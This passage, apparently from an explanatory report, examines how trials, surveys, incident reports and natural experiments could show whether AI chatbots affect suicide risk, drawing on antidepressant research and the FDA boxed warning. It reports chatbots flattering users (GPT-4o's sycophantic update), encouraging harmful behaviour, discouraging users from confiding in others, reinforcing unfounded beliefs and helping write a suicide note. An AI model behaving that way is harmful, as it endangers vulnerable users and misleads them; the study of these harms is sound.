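In December 2016 the FDA removed the boxed warning from varenicline, as its outside advisers had recommended. It also removed the part of bupropion's boxed warning about people quitting smoking, but kept the part about suicidality because bupropion is also an antidepressant. The FDA kept an ordinary warning about psychiatric side effects on both labels and added the trial's results. It reasoned that most of these side effects had not led to serious consequences such as hospitalisation, and that the benefits of quitting outweighed the risk.

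The evidence was much stronger for people without a psychiatric diagnosis. Among people with a diagnosis, events were 2.7 percentage points more common on varenicline than on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 5.4 points. The difference was 1.6 points in the trial's original analysis, which must have counted events differently from the FDA.

Beard and colleagues, some of whom had worked for the manufacturers, used the published results of EAGLES to assess whether the trial had found evidence of no effect or too little evidence either way. They calculated Bayes factors, which here divide how well the data fit an increase of roughly the size the trial was designed to detect by how well they fit no increase. By convention, a value below one-third is evidence of no effect. For people without a diagnosis, the value was 0.08 for both drugs. For people with one, it was 0.52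 for varenicline and 0.71 for bupropion, so the data fit no increase better but were inconclusive.

The choice of outcome mattered here too. *Antidepressants for smoking cessation* took over 95% of its data on psychiatric events from EAGLES. The review counted psychiatric events of any severity and concluded that bupropion does increase them.

EAGLES also provides weaker evidence about suicide than its role in removing the warning might suggest. Suicidality was only one part of the main outcome. With about 2,000 people per group, the trial could have reliably detected a doubling of suicidality only if at least 1.2% of the placebo group had it.

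Even so, researchers planning chatbot trials could copy much of EAGLES. The FDA made the companies pay for it, half the participants came from the group of most concern, and interviewers asked everyone the same questions. But more than seven years passed between the boxed warning and its removal, and a chatbot trial that took that long would report on a model no longer in use.

### A trial built into a model release

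A developer could get an answer much faster by building the trial into a normal release. The developer would randomly choose which users get the new model first, then survey a sample of both groups outside the chat. The following example of such a trial uses invented figures.

Before the release, the developer and an independent university team publish their plan. The main outcome is suicidal ideation or behaviour that is new or worse than at enrolment, reported within eight weeks on the self-administered C-SSRS. The team expects this in 2% of people on the old model and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2.6%. It will check the results four times, every two weeks, so it uses a significance threshold of 1.25% each time instead of 5%. This requires about 14,000 people per group. The team expects a fifth of participants to stop answering, so it will enrol 17,500 per group.

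The developer then invites a random sample of adult users. If one in 20 agrees, it must send 700,000 invitations to recruit 35,000 participants. Each participant learns that they may get either model, completes the first survey, gives an emergency contact and chooses whether to allow access to health records. A computer assigns the account to a model only after these steps. Both models have the same name in the app. The developer leaves them unchanged for eight weeks, apart from urgent safety fixes, which it makes to both.

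The university team sends out the surveys without knowing who has which model, and the developer never sees an individual's answers. An independent board sees the results for each group. After four weeks, 155 people on the old model and 180 on the new one have had an event. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the trial continues.

After eight weeks, 14,000 people in each group have answered. Events have occurred in 280 people on the old model (2.0%) and 364 on the new one (2.6%). The relative risk is 1.30 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.52), with six extra cases per 1,000 people. The analysis keeps everyone in their assigned group, including people who deleted the app in the first week.

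The team then checks whether missing answers could explain the result, since 3,500 people in each group stopped responding. The difference would disappear if, among those people, events had been 2.4 percentage points more common on the old model than on the new one. That is possible but would be surprising, because both groups had the same response rate.

The developer now has good evidence that the new model is worse than the old one for the kind of people who join such a study. It still doesn't know whether the old model is safer than no chatbot. To find out, it could pay a third group to avoid chatbots for eight weeks, although many might not comply. The trial is also too small to show much about suicide attempts. Studying those would require health records from many more people.

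Publishing the plan before the trial prevents the developer from changing the question afterwards. If the average distress score had improved slightly, for example, a developer without a published plan could have announced that result and left out the 84 extra cases.

### Consent and suspected harm

Researchers comparing chatbots should ask users for consent and have an independent ethics board review the plan, as OpenAI and MIT did. Technology companies often run A/B tests on users who don't know about them. Some people would defend doing the same here because the developer could have given everyone the new model without asking, so assigning it to half of them adds no risk. This argument has some force for the assignment itself, but it doesn't justify surveying people about suicide or obtaining their medical records, which they didn't agree to when they agreed to use the product.

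Researchers also must not give people something they believe is worse for them. The usual standard is equipoise, which means experts are uncertain which option is better. Comparing a new model with the old one normally meets this standard, because the developer believes the new model is at least as safe and was about to release it anyway. EAGLES tested drugs already suspected of causing harm, but they were also known to help people stop smoking, which the participants wanted to do. Researchers could ethically test whether showing a crisis line and sending a follow-up message the next day works better than showing the crisis line alone, but they could not remove the crisis line to measure how many more people were harmed.

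Developers have a reason to run trials early, while there is still real uncertainty about whether a model causes harm (equipoise). Once the evidence of harm is strong, nobody can ethically assign people to the model, and researchers can test only ways of reducing the harm.

The independent board needs the power to end the trial, and the published plan should include its stopping rules. The board can reasonably stop for harm on weaker evidence than it would require to declare a benefit, because participants could be harmed while it waits for more. But a trial that stops early tends to overestimate the effect, since the board is most likely to stop when chance has made the difference look large.

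The board should also decide in advance how to respond to a death. If the suicide rate is 14 per 100,000 a year, there is about an even chance that at least one of 35,000 participants will die by suicide within eight weeks, even if neither model affects the risk. The board should promptly review any death, including the person's conversations if they gave permission. A single death can't show that a model raises the risk, but the conversations might reveal a fault that the developer must fix immediately.

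### Helping participants at risk

If someone reports an intention to act on suicidal thoughts, the research team has to help, for instance by having a clinician call the same day. This may prevent some attempts, which makes a difference between the models harder to detect. Suppose one model doubles the risk of an attempt from 0.2% to 0.4%, and the calls prevent half the attempts in each group. The relative risk is still 2, but the researchers need about 23,500 people per group instead of 11,700 to detect it.

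No ethical trial can avoid this drawback, but researchers can keep it from biasing the comparison by offering the same help to both groups. They should also record how many people they contacted in each group. The main outcome in the example above is less affected because it counts the first report of worse ideation, which usually comes before any call.

### Who is left out

Researchers often deal with the danger by excluding people at high risk. The Therabot trial excluded anyone in treatment for active suicidality, according to its registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*. EAGLES excluded people its investigators considered at high risk of self-injury or suicidal behaviour. Exclusion protects these people during the trial, but they can still use the product outside it without supervision.

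Excluding people who have recently had suicidal thoughts can also hide the harm completely. Suppose they make up 5% of users, and a chatbot raises their risk of getting worse from 20% to 30%. For everyone else, the risk is 1% with or without the chatbot. A trial that excludes the 5% will find no effect, however many people it enrols. Among all users, the risk rises from 1.95% to 2.45%, an increase of about a quarter.

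Researchers can study people with suicidal thoughts if they take suitable precautions. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A One Arm Open Trial of a Smartphone Delivered Treatment* describes a study of an app for suicidal thoughts. Participants must have had active suicidal thoughts on at least five days in the past month and must name an emergency contact. The study excludes people who have recently been at acute risk. It has no comparison group and plans for only 20 participants, so it can't show whether the app works. But a chatbot trial could use similar entry rules, begin with a few closely supervised participants, and enrol more if the board finds no sign of harm. People in immediate danger would still need care instead of a place in a trial, so this design wouldn't show how the chatbot affects them.

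## Usage data, surveys and incident reports

People in immediate danger rarely enter trials, but they do use chatbots, and some appear in surveys, news reports, lawsuits and health records. These sources are quicker and cheaper than a trial. Their shared weakness is that people choose when to use a chatbot, and may do so because they are already getting worse.

### Suicide attempts before treatment

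Research on antidepressants shows how badly this kind of confounding by indication can mislead. Simon and Savarino (2007), in *Suicide Attempts Among Patients Starting Depression Treatment With Medications or Psychotherapy*, examined an American health plan's records of 131,788 courses of treatment. Suicide attempts were most frequent in the month before treatment began, next most frequent in the month after, and then declined steadily. The pattern was the same whether people started medication or psychotherapy. The most likely explanation is that people seek treatment when they are at their worst, and on average they then improve. Someone who looked only at the months after the first prescription would have seen a high risk that fell with time, as if the drug made people suicidal at first.

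The totals could mislead too. Over the nine months studied, patients prescribed antidepressants by a psychiatrist made 1,124 suicide attempts per 100,000, compared with 301 for those prescribed them by a primary care doctor. Doctors refer the patients they worry about most to psychiatrists, so Simon and Savarino don't treat the gap as evidence that psychiatrists are dangerous. Earlier research in the same health plan had found only slight differences between the two groups on standard measures of depression, so adjusting for those measures would have left most of the gap in place.

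The choice of baseline can determine whether a drug appears to lower or raise the risk of suicidal behaviour. Lagerberg, Fazel and colleagues (2021), in *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidal behaviour*, compared the rate of suicide attempts and deaths in the same 538,577 Swedes before and after they started an SSRI. The rate in the first month of treatment was 38% lower than in the month before treatment, but 4.5 times the rate a year before.

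Not every study finds that suicide attempts peak before treatment. Termorshuizen, Palmen and Heerdink (2016), in *Suicide Behavior Before and After the Start with Antidepressants*, report that people aged 18 to 24 made 408 attempts per 10,000 person-years while taking antidepressants, compared with 219 in the six months before. This fits the trial evidence of harm to young adults, but the rate may also have been higher during treatment because some people took the drugs in their worst weeks and stopped when they felt better. The guideline *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update* cites a pooled analysis of observational studies in which the increase in suicidal behaviour did not depend on age. In the trials it depended strongly on age, so at least one of the two kinds of evidence is misleading on this point.

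### How a helpful chatbot could look dangerous

Suppose 20,000 of a million people are in crisis in a given month. Half of them use a chatbot, compared with a fifth of everyone else. Without the chatbot, 5% of people in crisis would attempt suicide, and using it lowers this to 4%. The chatbot has no effect on anyone else.

| | Attempts among users | Attempts among non-users | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
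| In crisis | 400 of 10,000 (4%) | 500 of 10,000 (5%) | 0.8 |
| Not in crisis | 98 of 196,000 (0.05%) | 392 of 784,000 (0.05%) | 1 |
| Everyone | 498 of 206,000 (0.24%) | 892 of 794,000 (0.11%) | 2.2 |

The chatbot prevents a fifth of suicide attempts among users in crisis, yet users as a whole have more than twice the risk of non-users. If the chatbot had no effect, this difference would be slightly larger.

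Researchers could avoid this by comparing only people who were equally unwell, but severity is hard to measure. *Characteristics of Suicidal Patients Who Engaged in Suicide-Related Internet Use* describes a British survey of people who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Among those who had gone online for reasons related to suicide, 35% had such thoughts daily or almost daily, compared with 18% of the others.

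There are early signs that the same is true of chatbots. In an August 2026 preprint, *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, Heo, McBride and colleagues asked 58 people with depression or anxiety where they would seek help for suicidal thoughts. Participants were less likely to choose a chatbot than friends, family or professionals. But those with more severe anxiety were more inclined to turn to a chatbot, and anxiety had no such link with the other sources. The sample is small and the questions were about intentions, so the study can't show who actually uses chatbots in a crisis.

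Confounding can also make a chatbot look better than it is. If people first use it when they feel worst, most will feel better a month later whatever it does. A company could then publish a chart showing that distress fell among new users, even if the chatbot was useless or mildly harmful.

### What users report

Two studies from late 2026 give almost opposite impressions of chatbots, largely because they recruited different people. The first, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used a chatbot for emotional support. About half had had suicidal ideation in the past year, and 71% were in therapy or on psychiatric medication. The most common reason for choosing a chatbot over a person was not wanting to burden or worry anyone (62%), while 31% cited the cost of professional help.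 Three-quarters said their conversations were often or very often helpful, and 3% said they were harmful that often.

Participants with suicidal ideation reported about the same benefits as the others but more harm. The survey asked whether a chatbot had ever encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged the person from talking to others, or reinforced an unfounded belief. Among participants without active suicidal thoughts, 44% reported at least one of these, compared with 67% of those with active suicidal thoughts and 19 of the 21 who had been psychiatric inpatients in the past year.

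This could mean that chatbots treat vulnerable people worse, but people in crisis also raise more subjects that a chatbot can respond to badly, and they may interpret or remember replies differently. Frequent users didn't report more of this behaviour than occasional users, which is some evidence that harm doesn't simply increase with use. The survey can't separate the remaining explanations, because respondents answered all the questions at one time and had to recall the past year.

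Some users credit a chatbot with keeping them alive. Of the 107 participants for whom staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges was very or extremely important, 65 said that AI helped them do so often or almost every time. Varadarajan and colleagues also studied Reddit posts, including one that described talking to AI every day as terrible but life-saving. These accounts are good evidence that some people find chatbots useful in a crisis, but weaker evidence that chatbots save lives, because most people with suicidal urges don't act on them and nobody can know what these users would have done without the chatbot. A survey also can't include anyone who has died, so it would miss any deaths a chatbot caused.

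The second study, *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), analysed 185 accounts from people who believed a chatbot had done harm. A support group, the Human Line Project, had collected them through its website. The people affected wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the rest. Of the 185 accounts, just over half described delusions, eleven mentioned suicidal ideation and four described a death by suicide.

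Dividing 11 by 185 would not give the rate of suicidal ideation among chatbot users, or even among people whom chatbots have harmed. Nobody verified the accounts, and people decided for themselves whether to send one. The form for relatives and friends also offered a list of harms that included delusions, anxiety and deaths but not suicidal thoughts, so some writers may not have thought to mention them. (One of the study's authors runs the Human Line Project, and two others have research funding from OpenAI for unrelated work.)

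In most of the 86 accounts that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree, and it also let ChatGPT draw on earlier chats. Either change could have caused harm. But the number of users was also growing quickly, and the form opened in August 2025, when events from that spring and summer were fresh in people's minds. The timing is therefore a reason to investigate the two changes, but weak evidence that either caused harm.

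### Individual cases and lawsuits

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she hid the depth of her distress from her parents, best friend and therapist but described it to ChatGPT over several months. After her death, her family found the log, which runs to nearly 1,800 pages. ChatGPT had suggested the 988 crisis line, though it is unclear whether she contacted it. According to Speaking of Suicide (2025), a suicide prevention website, her mother, Laura Reiley, says ChatGPT also advised Rottenberg to seek professional help and confide in people close to her, but helped her write a suicide note. The family has not sued.

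A log like this can reveal a missing safeguard. ChatGPT received information that never reached anyone who could have helped. The log also suggests that confiding in a chatbot may take the place of confiding in a person, which Reiley believes happened to her daughter. But the log doesn't show whether Rottenberg would have told someone if she had never used ChatGPT. Many suicidal people tell nobody. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* cites a review in which about half of those who died by suicide had denied any suicidal intent in the preceding week or month.

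Other families have sued chatbot companies, alleging that the products led to or supported their relatives' suicides. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over chat logs and internal documents, which may show what it knew about a fault and when. But many suits end before a court rules, and a settlement does not establish that a chatbot caused a death. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, agreed to settle several lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*).

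Techdirt argues that blaming chatbots assumes a much better understanding of suicide than anyone has. This is a fair objection to claims about why a particular person died, but it doesn't justify disregarding the cases, since a company can fix a failed safeguard without knowing whether the fix would have saved that person.

Reported cases can't give a rate or an average effect, however many are collected. Families, lawyers and reporters look for chat logs after a death, but nobody searches the logs of people who felt suicidal, talked to a chatbot and came to no harm. Even a complete collection of harmful cases would leave out everyone the chatbot had helped.

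### How many deaths to expect by coincidence

A chatbot with enough users will have many who die by suicide, even if it has no effect on any of them. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, and about 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year:

1,200,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 108,000 deaths a year

That is about 300 a day. Because these people use ChatGPT in a typical week, many would have used it within days of their deaths.

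Both inputs are approximate. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or 9 per 100,000. The older average of 13, used earlier to calculate sample sizes, would give 156,000 deaths. The user count may include some people more than once, but it leaves out people who use ChatGPT only occasionally. NPR used a figure of 900 million users, which would give 81,000 deaths.

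ChatGPT's users also differ from the world's population. Young children very rarely die by suicide and seldom have accounts, so leaving them out raises the expected rate. Suicide rates and chatbot use both vary by country, sex and age. Differences in distress may affect the expected rate most. In Lagerberg and colleagues' study, people who had started an SSRI died by suicide at a rate of 69 per 100,000 a year, more than four times the rate for Sweden as a whole. If 5% of ChatGPT's users had that rate and the rest had the world average, about 144,000 would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect.

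Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) counted 11 suicides that people had linked to chatbots between March 2023 and December 2025. If only 1% of the 108,000 had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, there would be more than 1,000 such deaths in a single year by coincidence alone. So few cases are known mostly because people rarely check for chatbot conversations after a suicide. Rottenberg's family learned of her conversations only because a friend asked to see her laptop months later.

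The calculation doesn't show that ChatGPT is safe, either. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 10%, there would be 10,800 extra deaths a year, but that increase would be smaller than the uncertainty in the expected number of deaths.

### Reports without denominators

Drug regulators have long collected reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and companies. The FDA's database contains millions of these reports, but it doesn't record how many people took each drug without a problem. Dividing the number of reports by the number of prescriptions wouldn't give the true risk, because most harms go unreported and the share that people report varies.

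Researchers therefore compare reports with other reports, using the reporting odds ratio:

reporting odds ratio = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d)

Here *a* is the number of reports of suicidality in the group of interest and *b* is the number of other reports in that group, while *c* and *d* are the same counts for a comparison group. *Country-specific psychopharmacological risk of reporting suicidality comparing 38 antidepressants and lithium* (Eugene, 2024) applied this method to reports on 162,183 patients from 2017 to 2023. Among patients under 18, 470 had reports of suicidality and 5,712 had only other reports. Among those aged 25 to 64, the numbers were 2,569 and 98,325. The ratio is (470 ÷ 5,712) ÷ (2,569 ÷ 98,325), or about 3.1. Eugene reported a ratio of 7.4 after adjustments, with fluoxetine as the reference drug.

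These data poorly support Eugene's conclusion that the boxed warning for young people is still valid, though the conclusion may well be right. Every patient took an antidepressant or lithium, so the comparison shows only that reports about young patients more often concern suicidality. That could be because suicidal thoughts are more common at that age with or without a drug, or because doctors report fewer of the other side effects in young people. If *b* fell by half, the ratio would double with no more suicidal events. Some reports probably describe the illness instead of the drug's effects, since 59% of patients taking the drug because of a suicide attempt had suicidality recorded as a side effect.

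Publicity can also increase the number of reports when the number of crises stays the same. Suppose 1,000 people a year have a suicidal crisis that they blame on a chatbot. If 1% of them report it, a database would receive 10 reports. If a widely covered lawsuit raises that share to 5% the next year, the database would receive 50. In Eugene's data, the odds that a report concerned suicidality rose by 11% a year. The database can't show how much of that rise came from more events and how much from more attention.

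A report database for chatbots would still be useful for finding faults. If ten people independently describe the same dangerous reply from the same new version, the developer has good reason to investigate at once, and can establish that the reply occurred without knowing how many people used that version.

### Measuring harm against exposure

AI incident databases draw mainly on news stories, which makes their counts even harder to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues searched two of them for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicidal ideation or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But the estimated number of harms rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, mainly because two of the 2025 entries each covered many cases. One was about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal ideation.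 In the other database, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), matches rose from 8 to 77. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Their framework is meant to do better with public data. The analyst first writes a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure separately for two periods and grades the evidence for each. The trend is "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but each exposure is becoming less harmful. It is "concentrating" if fewer people are exposed but each exposure is becoming more harmful, and "receding" if neither exposure nor harm per exposure is rising. When the evidence is too weak,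 the analyst should call the trend unclassifiable.

For chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues estimated the following:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which Americans sought support about suicidal ideation or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Those in which the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share | 60% | 33% |

They classified the trend as mitigating, with a probability of 59%. The total number of bad conversations still rose by two-thirds, so harm can grow even while the share of bad conversations falls.

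Separating harm from exposure is a clear improvement on counting news stories, but the numbers in this example are much less convincing. The researchers applied OpenAI's 0.15% figure to every chatbot in both years, so the rise in exposure only reflects growth in users. The fall in bad replies comes from OpenAI's grades for its own models on deliberately difficult conversations. The result therefore adds little to OpenAI's claim that its replies have improved, and the grades don't measure whether a reply made anyone suicidal.

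### Natural experiments

In a natural experiment, something other than the user's state of mind determines who uses a chatbot, or which version they use, and when. Researchers then compare outcomes much as they would in a trial, but each design depends on an assumption they can only partly check.

| Design | Comparison | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Same person over time | Periods with and without use | People don't start or stop because their mood is changing |
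| Sudden model change | Just before and just after the change | Nothing else that affects suicide risk changed at the same time |
| Outage | Hours with and without the service | The outage is unrelated to distress, and users don't switch to another chatbot |
| Staggered release | Places or groups that get a feature early or late | Without the feature, both would have followed the same trend |

Comparing people with themselves controls for everything about them that stays constant, such as their childhood or a long-standing illness. It doesn't control for a crisis that leads them to seek help, so Lagerberg and colleagues don't claim that SSRIs caused the fall in suicidal behaviour. For example, some patients may have started the drug in hospital after an attempt, and the close supervision there could explain part of the fall. The design is also poorly suited to studying deaths, because a person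 who dies before starting treatment never enters the study.

Researchers could survey the same chatbot users every week and compare their weeks of heavy use with their weeks of none. If people talk to a chatbot more in bad weeks, the chatbot will look harmful even if it isn't. Checking whether use in one week predicts worse suicidal thoughts in the next would help, but people may also turn to a chatbot when they sense a bad week coming. This design is the least convincing of the four when users choose for themselves when to use the chatbot.

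A model change can greatly alter how a chatbot responds to suicidal thoughts. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. For five chatbots the researchers tested two successive versions, and in all five the newer version stopped recommending help sooner. In the two OpenAI pairs, persistence fell by about half. Nobody knows whether stopping sooner is better or worse for the user. Because users don't choose the date of a model change, researchers could investigate by comparing survey answers or hospital records from the weeks before and after it.

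When two changes happen at about the same time, as with ChatGPT's sycophantic update and memory feature in April 2025, their effects are hard to separate. A change of version may also upset users in itself. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) cites research in which users of AI companions reported significant distress when the AI's behaviour changed. A study of the first two weeks after an update might therefore measure distress at losing the old version more than the effect of the new one.

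An outage is harder to confuse with other events, but it is usually too short to detect a change in suicides. At 108,000 deaths a year, about 74 users would die by suicide during a six-hour worldwide outage if the outage had no effect. Chance alone could easily make the number anywhere from 57 to 91, which would hide even a 20% change. Calls to crisis lines would be a better outcome to measure because they are more frequent and have exact times. Even then, researchers would learn only what happens when regular users suddenly lose access, not about effects that build up over months.

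When a company releases a feature in stages, researchers can use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose suicidal ideation rises from 2.0% to 2.6% in a region that gets the feature in March, and from 1.8% to 2.0% in one that doesn't get it until June. The estimated effect is the first rise minus the second, or 0.4 percentage points. The regions can start at different levels, but the estimate is valid only if their rates would have changed by the same amount without the feature. This assumption could easily fail if the company releases the feature first to its heaviest users, or in countries where use is growing fastest. Researchers should check that the two groups' rates moved in parallel for several months before the release. If the company chooses the order at random, the release becomes a randomised trial.

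*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used difference-in-differences on social media posts. It compared changes in the language of people who took up AI companions with changes in three comparison groups, and found the most marked and worrying effects in expressions of suicidal ideation and loneliness. This method is more informative than simply comparing users with non-users because it allows for differences that existed at the start. But users chose when to take up a companion, and a breakup or bereavement could have led them both to do so and to write more about wanting to die. Confiding in a companion may also have made them more open about suicidal thoughts.

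## Deciding whether to warn: the boxed warning and its effects on treatment

A regulator that finds evidence of harm must decide whether to warn people, but a warning can also do harm if it frightens them away from treatment they need. The FDA's boxed warning on antidepressants is the best-known example. Researchers have argued since 2007 about whether it protected young people or contributed to some of their deaths.

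### What the FDA told doctors

*A Tragic Unintended Consequence* (Khan, Arora and Prasad, 2026) reproduces the boxed warning from the 2006 label of Wellbutrin (bupropion), which followed the FDA's standard wording. The FDA stated that antidepressants had increased suicidal thinking and behaviour in short-term trials in children and adolescents. Anyone considering the drugs for a young patient had to balance this risk against the clinical need. Doctors had to watch for worsening, suicidality or unusual changes in behaviour, and advise families to do the same. The FDA also gave the risk as 4% on the drugs and 2% on placebo, and noted that nobody in the trials had died by suicide.

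Since 2013 the label has had a much shorter summary of the box, with one line on the risk and another on monitoring. A doctor who reads only the summary won't see the figures or learn that there were no deaths. The FDA also wants patients to get a plain-language guide with every prescription or refill, according to Ignite Healthwise, a publisher of patient information.

When Khan and colleagues complained about the warning, the FDA replied that it was meant to alert doctors that a patient who becomes more suicidal soon after starting an antidepressant may be reacting to the drug. A doctor who doesn't know this may assume that the illness isn't responding and raise the dose.

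In 2003, the UK regulator advised doctors not to give paroxetine to under-18s. The two advisory committees that met in September 2004 had the reclassified trial results and voted 15 to 8 for a boxed warning. Members who defended the decision argued that doctors, patients and families should hear about any risk so that they could discuss it openly.

Khan and colleagues say the committees' evidence was not statistically significant. That was true of almost every individual trial, but the pooled result was significant.

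### Weighing benefit against harm

The number needed to treat is how many patients must take a drug for one more to benefit than would have on placebo. The number needed to harm is the equivalent for a side effect. Each is 1 divided by the difference in rates between the drug and placebo groups. In the depression trials that Bridge and colleagues pooled, 11 more patients in every 100 responded to the drug than to placebo, so the number needed to treat is about 9. Suicidal thoughts or attempts were 0.9 percentage points more common on the drug, so the number needed to harm is about 111. For anxiety disorders other than obsessive-compulsive disorder, the number needed to treat is about 3 and the number needed to harm is about 143.

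Other estimates of the harm are higher. The FDA's counts imply a number needed to harm of about 77 across all conditions, and the 4% and 2% rates in the boxed warning imply 50.

These numbers are easy to misstate. Dara Sakolsky, a psychiatrist at the University of Pittsburgh, tells families that perhaps 1 in 146 patients will have a suicidal thought or behaviour, according to The Hospitalist, an American medical newspaper. That figure is close to Bridge's estimate of the extra cases on the drugs, rather than the total. By the FDA's counts, about 1 in 38 young patients on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and about half of those patients would have had them on placebo too.

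The numbers favour treatment for many patients, but they measure the effects of the drugs, and a warning has to be judged by its own effects. Suppose 100,000 young people with depression would take an antidepressant if there were no warning, and the warning deters 20,000 of them. By Bridge's figures, 2,200 fewer people will respond to treatment, and 180 will avoid suicidal thoughts or an attempt. Among the other 80,000, the drugs will still cause suicidal thoughts or attempts in 720. The warning benefits 540 people if closer monitoring lets doctors help half of those 720 in time, but only 180 if monitoring doesn't improve.

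Some of the 20,000 may have therapy instead, which would reduce the loss. Whether the warning does more good than harm depends on how many people it puts off and whether it improves monitoring.

### Whether treatment fell

*Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) identified 34 studies of the warnings' effects, 11 of which met its standards for research design. After the warnings, visits to doctors for depression fell by 20% to 40% and antidepressant use by 20% to 50%, as The Hospitalist reports. A separate 2009 study found that primary care doctors diagnosed 44% fewer new cases of depression in children.

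Khan and colleagues blame fear of lawsuits. If a patient dies, a doctor who prescribed an antidepressant may have to justify the prescription, while one who didn't can point to the warning.

The best-known of these studies used an interrupted time series. In this method, researchers measure a rate at regular intervals before and after an event and fit a line to the earlier points. They extend the line past the event and treat the gap between this projection and the actual rate as the event's effect. The simplest model is:

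rate = starting level + earlier slope × time + jump + change in slope × time since the event

The last two terms apply only after the event. The jump measures a sudden change and the change in slope a gradual one.

*Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) applied this method to records from 11 American health plans between 2000 and 2010. The plans covered about 1.1 million adolescents, 1.4 million young adults and 5 million older adults. The table compares actual and projected rates for the last quarter of 2006. The final column shows hospital treatment for poisoning by psychotropic drugs, which the researchers used as a stand-in for suicide attempts.

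| Age | Antidepressant use | Change in percentage points | Poisonings (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 17 | 31.0% lower | −0.70 | 21.7% higher (4.9% to 38.5%) |
| 18 to 29 | 24.3% lower | −1.22 | 33.7% higher (26.9% to 40.4%) |
| 30 to 64 | 14.5% lower | −1.62 | 5.2% higher (−6.5% to 16.9%) |

Spielmans and colleagues, who defend the warning, object that use among young people changed by less than a percentage point and basically levelled off. This is a fair criticism of the method, which can count levelling off as a fall. Suppose 2.0% of adolescents take antidepressants and the share has been rising by 0.05 points a quarter. The projected share two years later would be 2.4%, so if the actual share is still 2.0%, the result is a 17% fall relative to the projection, although no fewer people are taking the drugs. Part of the 31% is a fall of this kind. But "less than a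 percentage point" makes the change sound trivial, when the projection for adolescents was only about 2.3%.

Researchers also disagree about how long the fall lasted. Spielmans and colleagues cite a national survey in which the share of children on antidepressants dropped from about 2.25% to 1.75% after the warning and recovered by 2009. In the health plans that Lu and colleagues studied, use was still below its earlier level seven years after the first advisory.

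The same national survey provides the best evidence about who lost treatment. Antidepressant use did not fall among children whose parents rated their functioning as severely impaired. In a second study, of 40,309 young people with newly diagnosed depression, the share taking antidepressants fell from 42% to 35%, but the drop was not significant among those with major depression. The share who had therapy without medication rose from 37% to 44%.

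The second study offers limited reassurance because it includes only people with a diagnosis. If the warning made doctors reluctant to diagnose depression, some of those who lost care would be missing from the data. The survey avoids this problem because it includes children with and without a diagnosis.

There is less evidence on monitoring. Soumerai and colleagues found only one study that measured whether doctors were watching patients more closely, and it found no evidence that they were. Howell, in *The potential danger of unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, reports that monitoring stayed below 5%. Soumerai and colleagues urge caution about a conclusion that rests on so little research, as HMP Global Learning Network notes. The outcomes they list also don't include the one the FDA now emphasises, which is whether doctors recognise a bad reaction instead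 of raising the dose.

Howell also reports that the review counted 35 adverse findings, eight neutral ones and none showing the effects the FDA had intended. The 43 findings come from just 11 studies, so they are not all independent. Lu, Soumerai and Jeanne Madden co-wrote both the review and the 2014 study, so they were also judging their own work.

### Poisonings as a stand-in for suicide attempts

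Lu and colleagues counted poisonings instead of using hospital codes for deliberate self-harm, because the health plans recorded those codes inconsistently. To justify this, they cited a validation study in which 79.7% of such poisonings were suicide attempts. Two researchers who had worked on that study then objected. Spielmans and colleagues explain that the 79.7% came from Canadian patients and that the figure for Americans was 67.2%. The measure also missed about 60% of attempts.

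The false positives are a bigger concern than the missed attempts. Psychiatric News' *Are FDA Antidepressant Warnings Linked to Rise in Youth Suicides?* (2014) quotes the psychiatrist Mark Olfson, who pointed out that accidental poisonings had been rising for other reasons. If a third of the poisonings were not suicide attempts at the start, that third would have to grow by about 66% to explain the whole increase among adolescents, and roughly double to explain the increase among young adults. That is possible, but would be a large change in a few years.

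The result was weaker when the researchers counted poisonings by any drug. The increase among adolescents was 13.9%, and the increase among young adults disappeared. A broad count can hide a small increase among many unrelated events, but young adults had shown the largest increase on the original measure. The increases were also small in absolute terms, amounting to about 77 extra poisonings among 2.5 million young people.

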